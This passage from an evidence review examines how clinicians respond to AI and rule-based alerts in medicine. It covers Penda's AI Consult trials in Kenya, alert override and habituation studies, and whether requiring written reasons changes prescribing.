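The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A clinician seeing patients back to back would see about one fewer each hour. Acknowledging a pop-up takes seconds, so most of the extra time probably went on revising the record and the plan. Visits with few checks took about the same time in both groups, and the difference grew as the number of checks rose.

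When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those seen by clinicians with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered.

### The death of an infant

During the first month, an infant came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The clinician had access to AI Consult, which generated several red flags recommending that the child's breathing be reassessed and oxygen supplied. The infant died. Penda's reviewers judged that acting on the flags would probably have prevented or reduced the harm.

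Red flags were not appearing reliably at the time, and Penda had not yet started tracking acknowledgements, so it was unclear whether the clinician had seen them.

This gap in the record matters because each possible explanation calls for a different remedy. If the flags never appeared, Penda needed to repair the software, and a stronger block with the same display fault might not have appeared either. If the clinician dismissed them without reading them, having to call a colleague might have prompted a second look at the child. If the clinician read them and disagreed, a second opinion or a clearer explanation of the danger might have helped.

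A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat also died, after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. In shadow mode, AI Consult had logged several red flags calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven for the group with the tool and five for the other. Penda's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

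### The randomised trial

The trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They published the trial in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

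The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher).

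The raw share of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjustment reverses this, probably because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in very different proportions. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the other. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, described the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures but added that it was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that the raw result went the other way.

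The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Earlier use of the tool may also have reduced the difference between the two groups. About half of Penda's clinicians had been using it until that month, and some of them probably ended up in the group without it, where they may have kept the habits they had learned.

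Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to those written with the tool. For example, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes in the earlier study may be avoidable.

### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red flags

The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-flag outputs. They rated 91.8% as safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely, 42.4% mostly), 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest as neutral.

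Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Only 232 clinicians ignored the advice altogether, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who followed some or all of it, most of them presumably in part. The usual failure was to follow only part of the advice. In the warfarin case, a doctor might book the blood test but forget to lower the dose. A recorded acknowledgement would look the same whether the doctor had done everything, half or nothing.

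Clinicians may have had reason to follow only some of the advice, because safe advice isn't always useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations help her about half the time and are seldom wrong. She described a case in which she got a yellow flag, which she was free to ignore, with advice to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

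The panel's verdicts also depend on what clinicians wrote down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this kind of rating at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, read feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients and didn't know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement.

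This makes the Penda results less reliable in two ways. If a clinician rejected advice because of something visible in the room but never wrote it down, the rejection would look unjustified to the panel. The tool's prompts may also have improved the notes more than the care, in which case the 13% figure overstates the reduction in treatment errors. The study by Abaluck and colleagues doesn't show how large either effect was in Kenya.

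The Nigerian health workers also followed about a third of the recommendations, but they chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance would predict. Physicians took over every patient's treatment, so the workers had less at stake than in ordinary practice. The result is still a problem for any soft block, because soft blocks rely on the clinician to tell good advice from bad.

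### Acknowledgement against a stronger block

Both Penda studies compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Neither compared acknowledgement with requiring a written reason or a colleague's approval. Clinicians left many red flags unresolved, so acknowledgement often failed to change the plan, but this doesn't show that a stronger block would have improved it.

It is unclear whether clinicians in the trial had to click to acknowledge a red flag. Korom and colleagues describe a compulsory acknowledgement in the earlier tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe a red signal for critical concerns and mention that clinicians could disregard the suggestions, but they do not describe an acknowledgement step. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds only that clinicians did not have to follow the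 advice, and NPR reports that the red flag popped up. The trial's tool was almost identical to the earlier one, so the step was probably still there.

The trial added no incentives or enforcement, so its figures are a better guide than the 2025 study's to what happens when a hospital only switches on the flags, although some of Penda's clinicians had been through the coaching just weeks before. The response rates in the two studies can't be compared directly because the 2025 study's left-in-red rate covers all visits, including those that never had a red flag, while the trial's percentages describe responses to individual red flags.

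Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. A current model would probably raise fewer wrong or pointless flags, so clinicians would have less reason to dismiss them, and each careless dismissal would do more harm. But better accuracy alone may not make clinicians read the flags more carefully. Penda's reviewers thought most of the red flags from the first month were good, yet clinicians that month left nearly as many visits in red as colleagues who couldn't see the flags.

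The panel considered 4.2% of red-flag advice unsafe or inappropriate. This is an argument against a block that clears only when the clinician makes the recommended change, because it would have pushed clinicians towards a bad change about once in every 24 red flags. Requiring a second person to release the block would avoid this if that person was better than the first at recognising bad advice. A hospital could test this with Penda's method by randomly assigning some clinicians to acknowledge severe flags and others to obtain a release, then having physicians who examine the same patients judge the resulting plans.

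## Whether acknowledgements become routine

Clinicians at Penda often acknowledged a red flag and changed nothing, and there was no way to tell from the record whether they had read it first. Hospitals have faced the same uncertainty for much longer with rule-based alerts, mostly about drug interactions, allergies and doses. Override rates for those alerts can't be applied directly to AI flags, which may be rarer and more accurate. But the same clinicians will see both, so they could start dismissing AI flags out of habit too.

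### Three explanations for a high override rate

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of rule-based alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In a later study of two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, prescribers overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The system raised more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient.

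An override rate of 95% could mean that the alerts are wrong, that clinicians read them and disagree, or that clinicians no longer read them. Suppose that 15 alerts in 100 call for a change of plan, roughly the share estimated earlier for the Leuven hospitals. A doctor who reads every alert and always decides well will override 85 of them. A doctor who reads none will override all 100, including the 15 for dangerous orders, but the record will still look respectable because reviewers will find the other 85 overrides appropriate.

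Reviewers can separate the explanations by judging whether the risk in each alert applied to the patient, then comparing how clinicians responded when it did and when it did not.

| Explanation | When the risk applies | When it doesn't apply | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alerts are mostly wrong | Few overrides | Nearly all overridden | Most alerts fall in this column |
| Clinicians read them and disagree | Many overrides | Nearly all overridden | The record shows a safeguard, such as a booked blood test |
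| Clinicians no longer read them | Same override rate as for irrelevant alerts | Same override rate as for relevant alerts | Clinicians close the box too fast to read it |

Real hospitals will have a mixture of all three, and the mixture may differ between two alerts on the same ward.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* judged the relevance of 20 frequently overridden medication alerts separately from doctors' responses to them. Many doctors seemed to accept an alert by withdrawing the order but then entered it again, so the study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that counts only responses on the alert screen would record those cases as successes.

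### Whether the overrides were appropriate

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined a prescribing system used by 36 primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals' experts had repeatedly cut back the drug-interaction rules, so the system should have produced few pointless alerts. The alerts studied were soft blocks that required the prescriber to pick a reason from a list before proceeding. Prescribers still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts.

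The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. A panel judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate. In 45 of these, the drug combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, and in 34 it could cause serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to too much serotonin. The 32% may overstate the problem among ordinary prescribers, because the sample came from the heaviest overriders. The panel also judged most overrides by the pair of drugs, so it could have called an override inappropriate even when the doctor had a good reason to take the risk for that patient.

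The other 338 overrides were acceptable in principle, but not all were safe. The researchers checked the charts and found that prescribers had done what their stated reason implied in 214 cases. Prescribers had promised to monitor the patient in 121 overrides, and the monitoring took place in 43 of them. Overall, 214 of the original 496 overrides (43%) were both acceptable in principle and carried through.

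Even this may be too favorable to the prescribers. The sample included 14 overrides of the pairing in the warfarin case, and the panel marked only one override in the whole sample as inappropriate because of bleeding, so it must have accepted nearly all 14 on the condition that the doctor monitored the patient. But the researchers counted an INR test as monitoring if the doctor ordered it within three weeks. The bleeding risk in the earlier example was highest in days six to ten, so a test on day twenty would have counted even though it came after the period of highest risk.

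Whether reviewers judge an override appropriate can depend more on their criteria than on what the prescriber did. In the study by Slight and colleagues, reviewers judged 68% of drug interaction overrides appropriate. Another study by several of the same researchers, listed by Poly and colleagues, covered outpatient alerts over the same three years and found the same 60% override rate for drug interactions, but its reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. The samples differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

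Across the whole review, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interactions and from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergies. The 0% comes from an intensive-care study of cases in which clinicians had dismissed the warning as inaccurate. Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, much more so than the physicians who rated treatment plans at Penda. The reviewers worked from written criteria, which makes agreement easier even if the criteria are wrong.

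An inappropriate override is poor evidence that the prescriber was not paying attention, because they may have read the warning and misjudged the danger, or believed that someone else was monitoring the patient.

### Harm after inappropriate overrides

The most detailed evidence on harm comes from a study of six intensive care units at one institution between July 2016 and April 2017. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*, the researchers reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. They then counted actual and potential adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine). Poly and colleagues give the rates as 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

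These rates imply about 74 events after some 450 inappropriate overrides and about 55 after some 2,000 appropriate ones. So around four in ten events followed an override that the reviewers had judged appropriate. Some of these events presumably resulted from known risks that a doctor accepted because the patient needed the drug. A block that stopped every inappropriate override would not have prevented the events that followed appropriate ones.

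The difference in event rates between inappropriate and appropriate overrides also varied with the type of alert. For drugs that the kidneys clear, there were 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones. For dose alerts, there were 17.6 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 11.1 per 100 appropriate ones, so the reviewers' judgements were much less useful for identifying dangerous overrides.

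The same analysis linked inappropriate overrides to 2.25 extra days in intensive care. Very sick patients take more drugs and stay longer anyway, which could explain part of both the harm and the longer stays, so these results don't prove that the overrides caused the harm. Still, a sixfold difference is large, and smaller studies in the review found differences in the same direction.

Serious harm may be rare in absolute terms. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study of intensive-care alerts, which looked back at more than 47,000 overrides. That study found the vast majority appropriate and identified seven adverse drug events. The later study followed patients as they were treated and also counted potential events, which probably explains much of the difference. Together, the two studies suggest that most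 overrides do no harm and that the harmful ones are concentrated among those a careful reviewer would have questioned.

### Seconds on screen

Dwell time, or how long an alert stays open, comes closer to measuring attention. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. The study left out drug-interaction alerts because the system couldn't time them, and most of the pop-ups it covered concerned missing data, paperwork or forgotten tasks.

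Safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for other alerts. One safety alert warned that a patient had both an anticoagulant and an epidural, and that the clinician should check with anaesthesiology. Its 26 words take about six seconds to read at an ordinary speed. If other safety alerts were of similar length, around half closed before anyone could have read them in full.

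But a clinician who has seen an alert before doesn't have to read it through. Elias and colleagues accept that people may recognise a familiar alert and decide correctly within three seconds. They also suggest that safety alerts may have taken longer because they were rarer, perhaps harder to interpret, and more likely to require typing or a changed order. Longer dwell time therefore doesn't prove that clinicians took safety alerts more seriously.

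The best evidence of habituation comes from following the same people from their first exposure to a new alert. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) could do this in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* because a Singapore hospital campus had introduced a custom-built warning about urinary catheters left in too long. The warning appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the warning until the record was next opened. It appeared more than 30 times for the average patient.

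Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed it within three seconds in 72.5% of all appearances, and within one second in 13%. Average handling time fell from 5.90 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert to 2.43 seconds the sixtieth time. Interns and senior specialists behaved similarly.

The researchers also built a score for the strength of each doctor's habit, which they updated after every alert:

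new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × (action − old habit strength)

The action is coded as 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else. With a learning rate of 0.05, a doctor's score rises from zero to 0.40 after ten dismissals in a row and to 0.95 after sixty. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on the learning rate. The analysis compared each doctor's behavior at different times, so lasting differences between careful and careless doctors can't explain the result.

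The score is a weighted record of past dismissals, and something other than habit could link those to the next one. A doctor who had decided that a patient needed the catheter, but had not entered a reason, would keep dismissing the same alert for that patient. Someone opening the record to look up a blood result had no reason to deal with the catheter. Wang and colleagues describe their finding as an association. They measured directly that doctors got faster at dismissing the alert, and a dismissal in under a second leaves little time to read it. They did not measure whether the faster dismissals were worse decisions.

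Elias and colleagues saw a similar but smaller change with a new outpatient alert about uncontrolled blood pressure. Clinicians had to choose or type a response, and the median time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 in the third, where it stayed. Some of that drop must come from clinicians learning where the options were.

### Repetition and workload

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. The first is overload, where clinicians receive too much information, much of it useless, and can't pick out what matters. The second is desensitisation, where clinicians respond less to any alert as it is repeated, even a good one. A hospital would cut useless alerts to address overload, but change the look of old ones to address desensitisation.

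The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians with more patients or visits were no more likely to ignore reminders.

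Repeated reminders are often irrelevant, for example when a patient has already refused the vaccine. Clinicians may therefore have accepted fewer reminders because they correctly judged them unhelpful, as much as because they were tired and inattentive. Ancker and colleagues could not check by hand which alerts were useful because there were too many.

A test of desensitisation examined how 46 clinicians responded to six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination in older patients. Many of those patients had probably had the injection elsewhere by late in the season.

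When a clinician in the study had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. This is weaker evidence of routine overriding than it appears, because clinicians in this network accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts in the first place, leaving almost no room for the override rate to rise. When a clinician had accepted the first alert, they overrode 58.4% of the repeats. This difference suggests that clinicians tend to stick with their first decision, although it may also mean that the accepted alerts were better ones.

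The New York and Singapore results can both be right. Clinicians might get quicker at handling an alert without accepting it any less often, because they recognise it and do what they did last time. Exposure also differed greatly between the studies. Some Singapore doctors saw the catheter alert hundreds of times, whereas a reminder qualified for the New York analysis if ten clinicians had seen it five times each.

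A severe AI flag at sign-off could be far rarer than either. At the imaginary hospital with 95% specificity, a doctor who signs 25 discharge summaries a week would see a flag about three times a fortnight, and at 99.5% specificity about once every three weeks. At those rates, the flag alone seems unlikely to produce a strong habit. But the doctor will also see every other pop-up in the record system, and *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* warns that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. If a rare flag appears in the same grey box as the billing reminders, clinicians might respond to it as they have learned to respond to those reminders.

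Evidence from longer periods is harder to interpret. The same review cites two American academic centres where the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, but the staff, patients and alert rules could all have changed in that time. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed one hospital for 18 months and found that overrides increased more among doctors who received more alerts. Habituation could explain this, but so could a system that sends its least useful alerts to the doctors who prescribe most. Neither study observed whether clinicians read the alerts.

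### How junior doctors describe it

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, asked 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites how they process an alert when it appears. Sometimes the doctors didn't notice it. More often they identified it by a title, colour or keyword and closed it without reading the rest. One compared the work to "whack-a-mole", and another described remembering only that an alert was irrelevant, not which drugs it named.

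That second doctor's account should worry anyone designing a severe flag. The doctor had read the alert once and made a judgement that could have been sound, but kept relying on it on later days, after the basis for it had gone. If the patient's kidneys had failed in the meantime, the same alert would have needed a different response.

Several doctors broke the habit after making a mistake or changing jobs, but later returned to it. One said that when nothing had gone wrong for a long time, the brain became complacent again. This is a reason to doubt that one training session on a new AI flag will have a lasting effect.

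The interviews also show why dwell time is hard to interpret. Many doctors didn't feel fatigued by alerts they recognised and closed at once, and they found some of these useful as quick prompts. The alerts that wore them out included ones that took effort to understand. A doctor may therefore spend a long time on an alert because the screen is confusing, or close it quickly after a useful reminder. Newton and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask clinicians about fatigue as well as measure their behaviour. The sample was small and partly recruited through personal contacts, so the study can't establish how common each experience is, but it does show that the same override rate can result from several kinds of thinking.

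### Approving an AI draft

Clinicians increasingly approve text that an AI model has written, such as a reply to a patient or a discharge summary. The click looks much like acknowledging a warning. But a doctor who dismisses a warning unread still follows their own plan, which they thought about at least once, whereas one who approves a draft unread may send out a plan that nobody has thought about.

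An error in a draft is also harder to find because nothing marks it, whereas a warning identifies the drug and the danger. If an AI model wrote the warfarin patient's discharge summary and left out the blood test, the doctor would have to notice the omission.

Improving the AI model should make clinicians less likely to ignore its warnings, because they probably learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. It may also make them more careless in reviewing its drafts, since they probably come to trust drafts that are usually right.

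An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strong this trust can be, though it tested suggested image readings rather than drafts. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product, which suggested a category for each one. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build the product's credibility, then planted errors in 12 of the other 40.

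| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and 30% of them were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system with that error rate. A real system's errors would be rarer, which could make them even harder to catch. But these radiologists had no patient waiting for the result, and people may take more care when a mistake would hurt someone.

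Early experience with drafted replies to patients is more reassuring. Tai-Seale and colleagues, whose work appears in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, examined 10,679 replies in live primary care. Doctors with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and made substantive edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in several pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used.

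These clinicians weren't approving drafts blindly, but they were using a new tool whose drafts often needed correction, and those conditions keep people alert. An edit also shows only that the doctor read the part they changed. A doctor who shortens a greeting may still miss a wrong dose two lines down.

In a Mass General Brigham study, 58% of GPT-4's draft replies were acceptable without editing, and 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited. A doctor who approved 20 such drafts a day without reading them would send more than one unsafe message a day on average. Newer models presumably do better, but if only one draft in 500 were unsafe, a doctor could approve them unread for weeks before sending an unsafe one.

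### What an acknowledgement click records

When a clinician clicks "Seen", the log can show that the software displayed a warning and that someone using that login closed it. That record is useful, because nobody could establish even that much in the case of the infant who died after a visit to Penda. But the click can't show that the clinician read the warning or weighed it against the patient's condition.

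Also recording how long a warning stays on screen can help identify warnings that weren't read, but it can't confirm that a doctor read one. A doctor who closes an unfamiliar 26-word warning in under a second almost certainly hasn't read it, but one who leaves it open for 20 seconds may have been reading it or answering a nurse's question.

The clinician's next action is usually better evidence of understanding than the speed of the click. If the doctor in the warfarin case clicks "Seen" and then books an INR test for day three, they very likely understood the danger.

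## Requiring a written reason

A click on "Seen" shows little about what the doctor was thinking, so a designer might require a written reason instead. This is still a soft block, because nobody else has to agree with the reason.

Having to give a reason might improve the decision, since the doctor has to pause and may think harder if colleagues will read the answer. The reason could also later show a pharmacist that the doctor knew about the warfarin, and help the people who maintain the flags learn why doctors reject them. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list similar purposes and add legal protection, but they had no data on which reasons serve these purposes.

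These purposes can conflict. A doctor who thinks a flag is useless might say so to the maintenance team, but would probably write something more diplomatic in a record that colleagues can read.

### A painkiller trial and an antibiotic trial

Two randomised trials of rule-based alerts had different results. One tested alerts about combining warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen. *Warfarin + NSAIDs*, by Malone, Horn and Hansten, explains that NSAIDs make platelets less able to clot and can cause stomach ulcers, so taking them with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.

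*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about prescribing warfarin and NSAIDs together. The control group got a commercial alert that required no response, and the other group got a custom alert that required one. Veeva's trial listing, *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*, describes the custom alert as asking for a "reason for override". The trial ran for 16 months at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals.

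Clinicians dropped the order after 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 commercial ones (28%). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22% higher with the custom alert, but the confidence interval ran from 31% lower to more than twice as high. The trial found no sign of a benefit but can't rule out a moderate one. The alerts were rare, about one for every two clinicians over the whole trial, so rarity alone doesn't make clinicians heed a warning.

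The antibiotic trial enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, is based on the idea that clinicians who prescribe unnecessary antibiotics may already know the guidelines, in which case more teaching may achieve little. The researchers randomly assigned practices up to three interventions for 18 months. One, called accountable justification, prompted clinicians to type a reason into the patient's record when they prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that doesn't call for one, such as flu.

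In practices with this prompt, the share of such visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because every clinician had received training and knew about the study. The prompt reduced the share by an estimated 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), or about one fewer prescription in every 14 visits.

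Northwestern Medicine's *Can Interventions Reduce Antibiotic Overuse?* gives a larger figure, one in every eight patients, but that covers both the written reason and peer comparison, a regular email showing clinicians how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers. The figure seems to be the sum of the two effects, 7.0 and 5.2 points.

### Why the results differed

The most important difference between the trials may be what the control groups received. In the Philadelphia trial, both groups saw a warning, so the trial measured only the added effect of requiring a response. The control group in the antibiotic trial saw no prompt during the visit, so that trial measured the combined effect of a reminder and a request for a reason.

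Another of the three interventions used a pop-up that listed treatments other than antibiotics but didn't ask clinicians for a reason. Its estimated effect was a 5.0-point reduction, with a confidence interval from a 7.8-point reduction to a 0.1-point increase. That isn't far from the 7.0-point reduction with accountable justification, so a well-timed reminder could account for much of that intervention's benefit.

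It may also matter who can see the reason. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes the prompt as used in a pilot study. It summarised the guideline and told clinicians that colleagues would be able to see their reason in the patient's record. Clinicians could leave the box empty, but the record would then show that they had given no justification. If they cancelled the antibiotic, the prompt closed and left nothing in the record. The Philadelphia alert may have lacked this social pressure, but neither trial compared a visible reason with a hidden one. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children, found that interventions with accountability and feedback worked more consistently than stand-alone digital tools. This is consistent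 with an effect of social pressure, but it doesn't separate accountability from feedback.

A third possibility is that the antibiotic prescriptions were harder to justify. Flu doesn't respond to antibiotics, and a clinician can leave the prescription out. Prescribing warfarin with an NSAID is more often a judgement call. The risk depends on details such as whether the NSAID is topical diclofenac, a skin gel, which is the first question in the decision table by Malone and colleagues. A doctor with a decent reason for the combination can type it and prescribe as planned, despite the alert.

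The pilot study gives some support to this third explanation. It randomised 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic and found no effect of the justification prompt on unnecessary antibiotics. Unnecessary prescribing fell to about 5% of visits with and without the prompt, which left little room for a difference, and clinicians in the same clinic may have influenced each other. But the prompt also had no apparent effect across all respiratory infections (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.39), for which clinicians still prescribed antibiotics in 24% of visits. The other two interventions each lowered the odds of an antibiotic prescription for these infections by more than a quarter. Many of these patients had conditions that can justify an antibiotic, so their clinicians often had an acceptable reason to give.

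The trials also measured different outcomes. The antibiotic trial counted prescriptions across all eligible visits, so its results reflected clinicians who learned to avoid the prompt by not prescribing. Strom and colleagues counted only what happened after an alert appeared. If a clinician stopped combining the two drugs, no alert appeared and the improvement wasn't counted. The custom alert did appear less often than the commercial one (464 times against 560), but that could be due to chance or a difference between the groups.

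The warfarin case in this report is closer to the painkiller trial. The combination is sometimes right and the alternatives have their own risks, so requiring a reason will probably stop few of these prescriptions. It might still lead more doctors to book a blood test, which Strom and colleagues didn't count as a success.

Even where requiring a justification works, the effect may depend on keeping the prompt. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* reports that 12 months after the antibiotic interventions ended, inappropriate prescribing had risen relative to the control practices. According to Northwestern Medicine, the benefit of peer comparison lasted longer. The researchers suggested that those clinicians had come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were, while the justification had relied on the prompt.

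### A trial with a machine-learning flag

There are no results yet on whether requiring a written reason improves clinicians' responses to AI flags at sign-off. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest trial, in 181 primary-care practices of UPMC, a health system based in Pennsylvania. A machine-learning model predicts each patient's risk of an opioid overdose over the next three months. Some practices get no flag, some get a flag that doesn't interrupt the clinician, and some get the flag plus prompts.

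Clinicians see a prompt for a brief reason when they start a high-risk patient on an opioid, order a high dose, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. They can dismiss the prompt, but it returns at the next visit where it applies. Any written reason, even a careless one, silences it for three months, so clinicians have an incentive to write something but not to write it carefully.

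Gellad and colleagues expect results by mid-2027, but the trial may not show whether requiring a reason helps. Practices with the justification prompts also get a prompt to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and the main outcome combines naloxone prescriptions with opioid dose and benzodiazepine use. The justification prompts most directly target the last two. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that adding all the prompts to the flag would raise the share of patients with naloxone by 3.4 percentage points, the share avoiding high doses by 1.4, and the share avoiding benzodiazepines by 0.6. A positive result could therefore come almost entirely from the naloxone prompt.

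### What clinicians enter

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides of rule-based alerts at six American Veterans Affairs medical centres. Prescribers had to type a reason to override a critical interaction alert, yet 53% of those fields were blank, probably because the software accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key. The researchers judged only 20% of the responses useful to the pharmacist checking the order. One of the most common entries was that the patient had been taking the combination, which doesn't tell the pharmacist whether the patient had tolerated it.

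Lists produce tidier records. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, analysed 6,551 overrides at a Saudi hospital in 2020:

| Reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 33% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 27% |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 26% |
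| No reason selected | 13% |
| Typed reason or "no reasonable alternatives" | Under 1% |

Alanazi and colleagues took the first two rows as a sign that physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of most interactions. But the researchers didn't check whether anyone monitored the patient or changed the dose. In the Harvard-linked practices described earlier, prescribers did only about a third of the monitoring they had promised.

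Wright and colleagues collected reasons from ten American health systems. "Will monitor or take precautions" was again the largest category, with 40% of about two million recorded reasons. "Not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk" together made up another 38%. A single site supplied two-thirds of the reasons, so these shares mostly describe one organisation. Only five of the ten sites offered a "will monitor" option, so the ranking also partly reflects which options were available.

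Of the 177 different reasons clinicians could choose from across the ten sites, 89 had nothing to do with drug interactions. They included "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Barrett's esophagus", a condition of the gullet. Many sites used one list for every type of medication alert, and some said their software allowed nothing else. Clinicians picked an irrelevant reason almost 85,000 times. Those entries are obviously useless, but a doctor who clicks the top item without reading may just as easily record "benefit outweighs risk", and nobody analysing the data could tell that the doctor hadn't read it.

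A short list of reasons doesn't guarantee that clinicians will choose one. At one site that offered 100 reasons, clinicians gave one for about 12% of overrides. At two sites that offered only three, they did so for 82% and 8%. None of these sites required a reason for every alert. Two other sites did, and they recorded a reason for every override, but more complete data isn't necessarily more accurate.

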